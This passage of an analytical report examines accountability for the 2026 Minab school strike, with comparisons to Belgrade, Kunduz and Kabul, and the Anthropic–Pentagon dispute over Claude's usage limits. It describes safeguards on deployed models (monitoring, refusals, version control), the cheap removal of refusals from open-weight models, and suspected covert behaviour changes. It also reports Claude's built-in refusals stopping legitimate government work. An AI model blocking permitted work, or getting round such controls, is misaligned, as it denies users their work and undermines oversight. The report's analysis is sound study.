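- The target's history would show whether the building came from an old war plan or from Maven's suggestions in the last weeks before the war.
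- Copies of the screens that staff used would show whether the warning about old data appeared in Maven or only in the databases behind it. If it was missing from Maven, the laundering argument would be much stronger.
- Time stamps would show how long each reviewer had the file open and whether anyone looked at a recent image. Comparing these times with earlier campaigns would show how much checking had changed.
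- Training material and messages would show why staff expected Maven to notice old intelligence, and whether anyone had told them otherwise.
- Any summary that a language model wrote of the file would show whether it left out the date of the intelligence.

The officials' account of a human error would be right if the target came from an old plan, every screen clearly showed the warning, and reviewers had enough time. If the warning was lost between systems, or staff skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, the way people used the software would be one of the causes. Investigators may find that both the old record and the software contributed to the strike.

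### The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

An earlier American strike shows that outdated data can lead to this kind of disaster without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times attributes the mistake to old maps and poor intelligence work, and adds that military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site.

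Thomas Pickering, an American undersecretary of state, gave China the official explanation that June. The embassy had moved in 1996 and American officials had visited the new building, but nobody had entered the new address in the targeting databases. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target before the strike but failed to stop it.

In both the Belgrade and Minab cases, some Americans knew or suspected the truth, but that information never reached the database, and later reviewers treated the database as proof. People at one organisation assumed that another had checked. The errors were different. The CIA was looking for a real arms agency in Belgrade and picked the wrong building, whereas the missile at Minab hit the building on the target list, but the list misidentified it.

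The Belgrade bombing supports the view of officials who called Minab a familiar human error. It also shows that such a mistake can happen without a huge target list, since the embassy was the only target the CIA nominated in that war. But the comparison cannot show that AI made no difference at Minab, because AI can still cause a particular instance of an error that people made before it existed. To measure what AI adds, researchers would need the kind of strike records that were also missing for Somalia.

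Both cases involved staff shortages. George Tenet, the CIA director in 1999, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Faster software does not solve this problem if it gives the same few people more targets to check, but it could help if commanders used it to check the records first.

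The official account of Belgrade mentions no automatic warning that the records were old. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, the databases did give one. Better software could also have compared each target with public maps and warned that a school stood there, a check some targeting experts have proposed since the strike. A commander would find that warning harder to dismiss than one about the age of a record, but could still dismiss it unless the rules required someone to look before approving the target.

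## Who answered for the Kabul, Kunduz and Minab strikes

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reprimanded six others and commended an employee who had raised doubts about the target. Nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon has announced no punishments. The aftermath of two other mistaken American strikes, both in Afghanistan, suggests what might be expected. Investigators did not attribute either strike to AI, but in both cases the error passed through several organisational layers.

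| | Kunduz, 3 October 2015 | Kabul, 29 August 2021 | Minab, 28 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 42 | 10 | More than 150 |
| Time until the military admitted a mistake | 3 days | 19 days | No admission by early December |
| Time until it made the findings public | Almost 7 months | About 2 months | Unpublished after 9 months |
| Discipline | 16 people, no criminal charges | None | None announced |

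### Kunduz

The Taliban captured the northern city of Kunduz in September 2015. American special forces were helping Afghan troops retake it, and the Afghans asked for an air strike on an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban held. An AC-130 gunship instead shelled a hospital about 400 metres away for half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, counted 42 dead: 24 patients, 14 staff and four people caring for relatives. MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to American officials days earlier, and the military had put it on its list of sites not to attack.

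Major General William Hickman led the investigation, and US Central Command published a redacted version of his report in April 2016. The gunship had taken off more than an hour early to help troops under fire, so its crew lacked a full briefing and a list of protected sites. The satellite link then failed, so headquarters could not send the list or see the aircraft's video. After what looked like a missile attack, the crew moved to a wider orbit, where their targeting system was less precise. When they entered the correct coordinates, the system pointed to an empty field.

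The crew looked for a building that matched the Afghans' description and settled on the hospital. After the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed to the right building, but the crew trusted the description instead. The American commander on the ground could see neither building and approved the attack based on what the crew told him.

Headquarters had two chances to intervene. About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of their target. Staff there had the list of protected sites but did not notice that the target was on it. Twelve minutes into the attack, MSF called to say that its hospital was under fire. Headquarters took about 17 minutes to realise the mistake, and by then the gunship had stopped firing.

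General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. He said this was not a war crime, because none of them knew the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. It suspended one officer from command and sent him out of Afghanistan, gave letters of reprimand to six people and letters of counselling to seven others, and sent two for retraining. It withheld their names, so outsiders cannot compare each penalty with what the person did.

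MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created by a protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The commission could not act without the consent of the United States and Afghanistan, and neither gave it.

### Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Intelligence reports warned of another attack, possibly involving a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August American drones followed such a car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. When he arrived home, a drone fired a missile at the car, killing him and nine members of his extended family, seven of them children.

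General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the strike "righteous". The New York Times then reported that the suspicious containers Ahmadi had loaded into his car held water. On 17 September, Central Command admitted that the strike was a mistake.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. He found that analysts had a credible warning but attached it to the wrong car. Confirmation bias then led them to see Ahmadi's ordinary errands as preparations for a bombing. Communication also broke down, so the people deciding on the strike did not have everything that other observers knew. The strike team thought no civilians were in the courtyard, although the video showed a child about two minutes before the launch. Said thought the child was easy to miss in real time. CNN reported that the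 CIA had also warned of civilians nearby, but only seconds before the missile hit.

Said left discipline to the commanders, although people often describe his inquiry as having recommended no punishment. He gave them little basis for punishment, since he called the strike an honest mistake and found no violation of law, including the law of war. McKenzie, then head of Central Command, and General Richard Clarke, head of Special Operations Command, proposed changes to procedure but no discipline. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December. His spokesman, John Kirby, described "a breakdown in process" and ruled out negligence, misconduct and poor leadership.

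The decision had a rationale, since the team had reason to fear an imminent attack and commanders who punish reasonable mistakes may teach their staff to hide them. But the team had eight hours, far longer than a Patriot crew, and Kirby's explanation did not identify who was responsible for the process that broke down. Documents obtained by The New York Times in 2023 showed that analysts had reported possible civilian casualties within minutes of the strike. Officials defended the strike for more than two weeks, and the military announced no discipline for that either.

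The two cases suggest that punishment depended less on the harm than on whether someone had broken a rule. Investigators found that people had violated the rules of engagement at Kunduz, but in Kabul they found only judgements that turned out to be wrong. An organisation with vague rules will therefore tend to find fewer people at fault.

### The unpublished Minab report

American forces normally assess a strike's results in three phases. According to Cohen, they finished the first two for Minab within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third phase, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence. By early July nobody had asked the DIA to do this, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike.

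The sources suspected that leaders feared what the DIA would find. A year earlier, a third-phase assessment had undermined President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The assessment leaked, the White House was furious, and the DIA's director later lost his job. An American official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase and that investigators should have no connection to agencies involved in the strike. That concern is reasonable because the DIA's own records were in question. One of the sources replied that both reviews could have gone ahead together and that the DIA's would have been useful evidence.

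The Pentagon gave the independent investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the case was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). He also said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In July Cohen's official attributed the continuing delay to the need to examine such long-standing failures further.

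By October, complexity had become harder to believe as the explanation for the delay. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the investigation had been all but complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers had told others in the Pentagon that the public would not see the findings before the elections on 3 November. A month after the elections, the Pentagon had still not published them. Complexity can explain some of the delay, since Hickman's team took months to investigate a single night, but it cannot explain why publication had to wait until after an election.

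The secrecy also made it harder to learn from the strike. Investigators had interviewed service members involved, but Cohen's sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews. Other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran and could have used the information to avoid the same mistakes.

Congress tried several ways to get the report. Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026) describes a threat, in a draft defence bill, to restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget. Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026) reproduces the senators' July letter, which set a 20 July deadline for the complete investigation, an unclassified public version, a plan to prevent a repetition, and a briefing.

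In September Thomas Massie, a Republican representative, introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth. DeCamp quotes the resolution's charge that Hegseth had dismantled the department's protections for civilians and removed its most senior military lawyers before the strike. Kime (2026), in *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*, reports that the House stopped the effort on 10 November by voting 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against him to a committee.

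When a reporter asked Trump whether he would hold anyone in his administration accountable, he answered, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty", according to Reader Supported News. The Associated Press describes an "accountability vacuum" and attributes it partly to Iran's government, whose use of the Minab strike for propaganda has made independent reporting harder. Minab's prosecutor announced a final death toll of 156 in April, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The United States has given the victims' families no official account of why their relatives died.

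### Four legal tests

Under the rule on feasible precautions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The rule comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not joined, but Just Security's analysis treats the rule as binding customary law. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available.

This test suits an error made up of small omissions, because a state can break the rule even if no one person did anything very wrong. Votel accepted that some of those involved at Kunduz had broken the law of war. Said found no breach in Kabul, where the team believed it had hours at most. The excuse for Minab is the weakest of the three, since the school was a fixed building whose new use was visible in ordinary satellite images. The American view of the law protects an attacker who reasonably and in good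 faith believes that a target is military. A lawyer who read the Minab file might have held such a belief. The military as a whole would have a much harder time calling that belief reasonable if one of its analysts had recorded years earlier that the site had changed.

A war crime requires a guilty mind as well as a breach of the rules. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, covers attacks intentionally directed against civilians or civilian buildings. The United States is not a party, although its own law also punishes some war crimes. Carelessness by several people does not amount to intent by any of them, so an error made by many people almost never meets this test. Michigan Public quotes a White House spokeswoman saying that the United States "does not target civilians". If that is true, it rebuts a charge of war crimes but not one of carelessness.

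Some lawyers would apply a lower standard. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, that recklessness, meaning the conscious acceptance of a serious risk, could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The officers who reportedly bypassed warnings about old data before the war with Iran would be the obvious people to investigate under this standard. But the warnings apparently concerned the age of many records, and nobody has reported that any of them mentioned a school. A prosecutor would have to show that an officer knew of a serious risk of hitting civilians and accepted it.

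Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of subordinates' crimes for failing to prevent or punish them. Just Security says that the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that standard to civilian superiors, but it also holds military commanders liable if they should have known. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. If the analysts, targeting officers and missile crew at Minab all made honest or careless mistakes, there is no war crime for their commander to answer for.

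**Dereliction of duty** is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces. It means neglecting a duty that one knew about or should have known about. According to Just Security, this is the most realistic basis for a prosecution over Minab, because it requires no intent to hit a school. A prosecutor could focus on one omission, such as failing to look at a current image, and ignore the rest of the chain.

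The test has three limits here. It requires a specific duty held by a specific person, and at Minab even the agency responsible for the record is uncertain. It covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst, Palantir's engineers or Hegseth. Article 43 of the same code also generally bars trials for offences more than five years old. An officer who neglected the record in 2019 could probably no longer be court-martialled, but one who skipped a check in February 2026 could be. The law therefore makes it easier to charge the people closest to the strike, even if the older omission mattered more.

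Such incidents have seldom led to prosecution. The only court martial over the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown was for dereliction and ended in an acquittal. After the Kunduz strike, commanders chose disciplinary letters and retraining over criminal charges. After the Kabul strike, Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said there had been no negligence, which left no basis for charges.

### The problem of many hands

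The difficulty of assigning responsibility is older than military AI. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, called it "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to what a government does, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson rejected two common answers. One is to blame whoever is at the top, but that person may have had little influence on the outcome. Leaders have also learned to "take full responsibility" in a way that has few consequences for them and ends the discussion. Thompson cited President Kennedy after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. The other answer is to blame the organisation as a whole, which treats the person who gave a warning the same as the person who ignored it.

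He proposed to judge each official separately by asking whether the official's act or omission contributed to the outcome and whether the official has an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Officials cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that others contributed too, or by pleading ignorance of something they should have found out.

Individual contribution to the Minab strike is easier to establish than it looks. If each missed check would have been enough to stop the strike, then everyone who missed one made the difference to whether it happened. Having six people involved does not reduce each person's responsibility to a sixth. Ignorance is harder to assess. The analyst in 2019 apparently knew that the site had changed but could not correct the target database from the tool in use. The officers who prepared the coordinates could have looked at a new image but may have thought that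 the DIA had already done so.

The Kunduz case was simpler because the same few people had both the relevant facts and the authority to act on them on the night of the strike. The crew could see that the target they had chosen did not match the one their targeting system indicated, and headquarters had both the coordinates and the list of protected sites. This may be another reason investigators found people to discipline there.

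Thompson's method does not settle how severe a penalty should be. An analyst who neglects one record among thousands makes a disaster only very slightly more likely. A penalty that reflected more than 150 deaths would seem unfair to that analyst, but the parents would find a penalty for neglected paperwork absurd. Courts face the same difficulty with drivers who glance at their phones, most of whom hit nobody.

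### The responsibility gap

Other philosophers argue that learning machines create a new problem. Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, and so may cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

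Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked who would be to blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers could say they had warned of the risk and could not control what the machine would learn. The commander who sent it into battle would not have chosen its targets. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that someone can answer for each death.

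None of the three strikes clearly has a gap of this kind. Every known failure at Kunduz and Kabul involved either people or familiar equipment faults. At Minab, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but they could have learned otherwise by testing it or asking the supplier, so their mistake did not result from a machine's unpredictable learning. The unpublished report could change this assessment, for example by showing that a model had ranked the building highly for reasons its developers could not have anticipated.

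Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, replies to Matthias in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap never results simply from how a machine works. People decide who will answer for a technology when they write contracts, laws and professional rules. If nobody understands a system well enough to answer for it, people can decide not to use it. Thompson similarly argued in a 2014 article for giving particular officials responsibility in advance for how an organisation is designed and for correcting its faults.

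Kabul supports this reply, because the gap in responsibility came from a job that nobody had created. As far as the published findings show, nobody in the strike team was assigned to argue that Ahmadi might be a civilian. Said recommended new procedures against confirmation bias, and commanders could have assigned someone to challenge the team's conclusions before the strike, which would have taken one person's time.

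Assigning someone a duty in advance helps only if that person also gets the time, information and authority to carry it out. Otherwise, the assignment just determines whom to blame afterwards, and can create the moral crumple zone that Elish described. Before the Minab strike, every entry in the target database had an agency assigned to keep it current, but no named person appears to have held that duty, and the DIA had given other work priority.

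The reply also assumes that someone will enforce the duties. At Minab, leaders who might share the blame control the evidence about who neglected which duties. If Johnson is right that such gaps are choices, withholding the report is one of them.

### Matching liability to authority

One way to combine these arguments is to hold people in each role responsible for what they could decide. Marcus Schulzke similarly argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that developers, commanders and politicians all set limits on what a weapon can do, so each should bear responsibility in proportion to their control. The table applies this idea to Minab, assuming the press reports are correct.

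| Role | What the person could decide | Liability that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who noticed the change in 2019 | Whether to record it, but not what the target database contained | None, if the analyst used the channel provided |
| Keeper of the target record | Whether to review and correct it | Discipline, if there was time to do so |
| Officers who prepared the coordinates | Whether to look at a current image | Discipline, or a charge of dereliction if they ignored a clear duty |
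| Commanders who bypassed the warnings | Whether to delay old targets | A criminal investigation and possible loss of command |
| Department leaders | Staffing, priorities and deadlines | Dismissal or impeachment |
| Software supplier | What the product checks and how clearly its limits appear | Contract penalties, if it misled users |

This arrangement puts the most serious consequences on the people who could have stopped the strike by waiting a day. It also protects the analyst, who might otherwise learn that recording a doubt only creates evidence against them. The CIA made a similar distinction after Belgrade by commending the employee who had raised doubts.

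Actual authority is hard to measure, however. If a targeting officer is free to question any file but has hundreds to finish by evening, much of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the deadline. But a deadline is a lawful order and rarely looks like an offence. Investigators would have to reconstruct how much time each person had and what happened to colleagues who refused. Without that work, liability would depend on formal position, which the proposal is meant to avoid.

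Suppliers are also difficult to hold to account. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, victims' families sued the US government and the makers of the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both, ruling that American law does not allow such suits over combat operations. A contract can still impose penalties, but only the government can enforce them, and it may not want to publicise a failure involving its own staff.

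In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted with criminal intent. Extending this liability to ordinary strikes would let families claim compensation without proving which of several offices had failed. After the Kunduz strike, the United States voluntarily paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, amounts too small to influence how a military plans its strikes. Larger mandatory payments might give a government a reason to keep its target records current.

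Taxpayers would fund the compensation, and the officers who ignored a warning would lose nothing, so compensation works better as an addition to individual discipline than as a substitute for it. Compensation would require evidence only that an American missile hit the school, which the first damage assessments indicated within a week. To discipline the right people, investigators would need the history of the target record, the warnings and the approvals. Their report on these has been with Central Command since April.

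## The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute over limits on use

A supplier can also limit what a military does by putting conditions on the use of its product. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its language model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department barred the company from its contracts, and two federal courts then disagreed about whether this was lawful. Nobody has linked the dispute to a mistaken strike, but the litigation produced unusually detailed evidence of how much control an AI company keeps once its model is running on a military network.

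### From the contract to the ban

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

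In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. Officials wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage the department's systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of declaring Anthropic essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

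More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the department and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no law allowed this wider boycott. Anthropic replied that it would keep both prohibitions and challenge any designation in court. The war with Iran began the morning after Trump's order, while Claude was still connected to Maven.

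The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

Other suppliers were more willing to accept the department's wording. According to press reports, Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement on the day of the ban. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows all lawful purposes, but says the model will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run its own safety software and keep employees with security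 clearances involved. Amodei called these arrangements "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff.

The two companies' limits on weapons sound similar, but Anthropic's prohibition applied even to autonomous weapons that the law allowed, while OpenAI's clause relies on the government's rules. American policy permits some autonomous weapons. OpenAI said its contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so that relaxing them later would not loosen the limit.

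### Two laws and two rulings

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either power.

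In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism of the department, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. Her main evidence was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

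On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on the second designation, voting two to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. He also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to reply. The law behind this designation lets the department delay notice in urgent national security cases.

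The judges disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently, with "any person" being broader than "an adversary". But they also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Katsas noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin described one such case, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

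Katsas and Lin also differed over a question an Anthropic executive had asked a software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. News reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Katsas wrote that the episode left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin stressed that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to it. A commander could reasonably worry about such a question, but it is weak evidence that a company would sabotage its own product.

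The second designation has remained in force. The appeals court refused to suspend it in April, and the judges were reluctant to manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports the government's argument that Lin's ruling did not affect the second designation.

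On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, it argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the judges will probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

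### What a supplier can still control

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Whether a supplier can do this depends on where the model runs. Customers of an ordinary commercial service send requests to computers that the supplier or its partners operate. On a classified network, the department or its contractor holds a copy of the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's internal numbers, so anyone with suitable computers can run it.

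| Means of control | Commercial service | Claude on a classified network | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Supplier can look for breaches | Binding, but supplier cannot see breaches | A licence that is hard to enforce |
| Trained refusals | Work | Work | Users can remove them |
| Monitoring | Supplier can detect and sometimes block misuse | Department keeps the results; no blocking | None by the supplier |
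| Version changes | Supplier can replace the model | Department decides when to install a new model | Users can keep an old version |
| Withdrawal | Supplier can close an account | Affects only future models and support | Impossible for copies already downloaded |

The middle column relies mainly on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut. It may not apply to other suppliers, because OpenAI described a different arrangement for its own model.

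Anthropic's two prohibitions were contract terms, which the contractors carrying Claude had also accepted. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It could not read the department's requests to Claude, so it depended on customers, contractors or journalists to report breaches. That information could be incomplete, as in the episode with the software contractor, when an executive had to ask another company what the military was doing with Claude.

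Trained refusals work wherever the model runs, because they are part of the model. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse help with chemical and nuclear weapons, for example, and to follow a set of written principles. But a model can respond only to what appears in a request. If an analyst asks it to sort a list of vehicles by size, the request may not show whether the list is for a traffic study, a training exercise or an air strike. A refusal can also stop legitimate work, as the disease-control agency found.

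Monitoring gives Anthropic much less control over Claude Gov than over its commercial service. The commercial safeguards can detect activity that the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited version of these safeguards that records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the system cannot block anything.

Claude does not change once it is installed on the department's systems. Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down, and must train a new model to replace it. Cloud providers and the department test each new model, and the department decides when to use it. This evidence rebuts the claim that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, and the government largely stopped making that claim. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivery. Testing may miss a fault that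 appears only in unusual conditions, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

A supplier's withdrawal therefore takes effect slowly on a classified network. The supplier can leave the old model running but refuse to provide a better one. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes a remark at the May hearing that AI in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". A military that cannot get the new version may soon be using an inferior model.

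Switching suppliers also takes time. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff must remove each connection to Claude separately. On 5 March the department gave itself 180 days, until 1 September. By 10 September, 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved elsewhere (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and the department expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The provisional order in California may have slowed the work, although it left the department free to change suppliers.

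Developers of open-weight models have almost no control over them after release. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted one. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the trained refusals from a Llama model for less than $200. A military that wants no restrictions from its supplier could use such a model, but it would have to do its own testing and support.

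As a controller in Leveson's sense, Anthropic had a goal and a good understanding of its model, but little feedback and few ways to act. The department could see how its staff used Claude but could not fully explain the model's answers. Neither side had all the knowledge that meaningful human control requires, and the dispute made them less likely to share what they knew.

### Who should decide

The department argues that elected leaders and the law should decide how the military uses its tools. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. A supplier's limits can also change. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Planners could not rely on a system without knowing which tasks the company would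 object to next year.

Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibition. Such calls would be unworkable in air defence, where a Patriot crew may have less than a minute to act. Amodei publicly denied that Anthropic had tried to limit use in an ad hoc way, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The two sides could have agreed on exceptions in advance.

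The word "veto" exaggerates Anthropic's power, because the company could neither see nor stop a prohibited use. But a department that honours its contracts would still have to comply with the prohibitions, whether or not anyone enforced them. The Pentagon's objection to them therefore makes sense even if a shutdown during a war was never possible.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that mistakes could have grave consequences. Amodei wrote to Michael that the limits reflected "our understanding of how these particular models behave". The Patriot shootdowns show why such knowledge matters, since the crews had never learned of the software errors found in prewar tests.

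A supplier's knowledge, however, justifies a warning better than a prohibition. The department could test Claude for a particular weapon and decide the risk was acceptable, as it does with other equipment. The argument also weakens if the models become reliable. But warnings are easy to ignore, as messages about old target data reportedly were before the Minab strike. A contract term would at least have required the department to negotiate before going ahead.

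On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do. For example, an agency may lawfully hold many separate facts about a person but lack the staff to combine such facts for millions of people, which a model could do quickly. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but Anthropic's expertise in building models gives it no special authority over privacy policy. Its stronger claim is that it may choose what to sell. The department was equally free to buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers.

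This makes the ban harder to justify than the department's original demand. Ending the contract would have let the military switch to a supplier that accepted its terms. The designation also excluded Anthropic as a subcontractor and could discourage other suppliers from describing their products' weaknesses. The government replies that ordinary contract powers would not have removed Claude from other companies' products. Lin pointed to purchasing rules that already restrict some subcontractors, and she found no record that officials had considered less severe measures.

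According to Lawfare's analysis, Claude raises real concerns about a vendor's reliability, but the designation went beyond the law. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who supported Anthropic in court, has argued that Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than a company and the Pentagon. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

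Anthropic's limits were also narrow. They allowed Claude to help identify places of interest and summarise intelligence for air strikes, as long as people made the decisions. If all the reports about Minab are correct, the limits would not have prevented that strike. Neither side's position offered much protection against hurried reviews of target lists.

### Decision sovereignty

In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) treat the dispute as a problem of system design. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over six parts of an AI-supported decision. The table applies their list to Claude on classified networks, using the evidence from the two court cases.

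| Part | What the state should control | Who controlled it in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The department, apart from the two prohibited uses |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles each task, and what happens if one fails | The department and its contractors, but with few alternatives to Claude |
| Version | When to install, replace or restore a model | The department, although only Anthropic could make a new Claude |
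| Constraint | What the system refuses and when it refers a case upwards | Shared, because Anthropic trained the refusals |
| Audit | Records of what the system did and why | The department had the records but could not fully explain the model |
| Action | Final approval, especially for lethal force | The department |

The department was thus weakest in routing and constraint. Until shortly before the dispute, according to Scientific American, Claude was the only language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. The department could have reduced its dependence by bringing in a second model earlier. Michael's memo concentrated on secret changes and shutdowns, which belong mainly under version control, where the department's position was much stronger.

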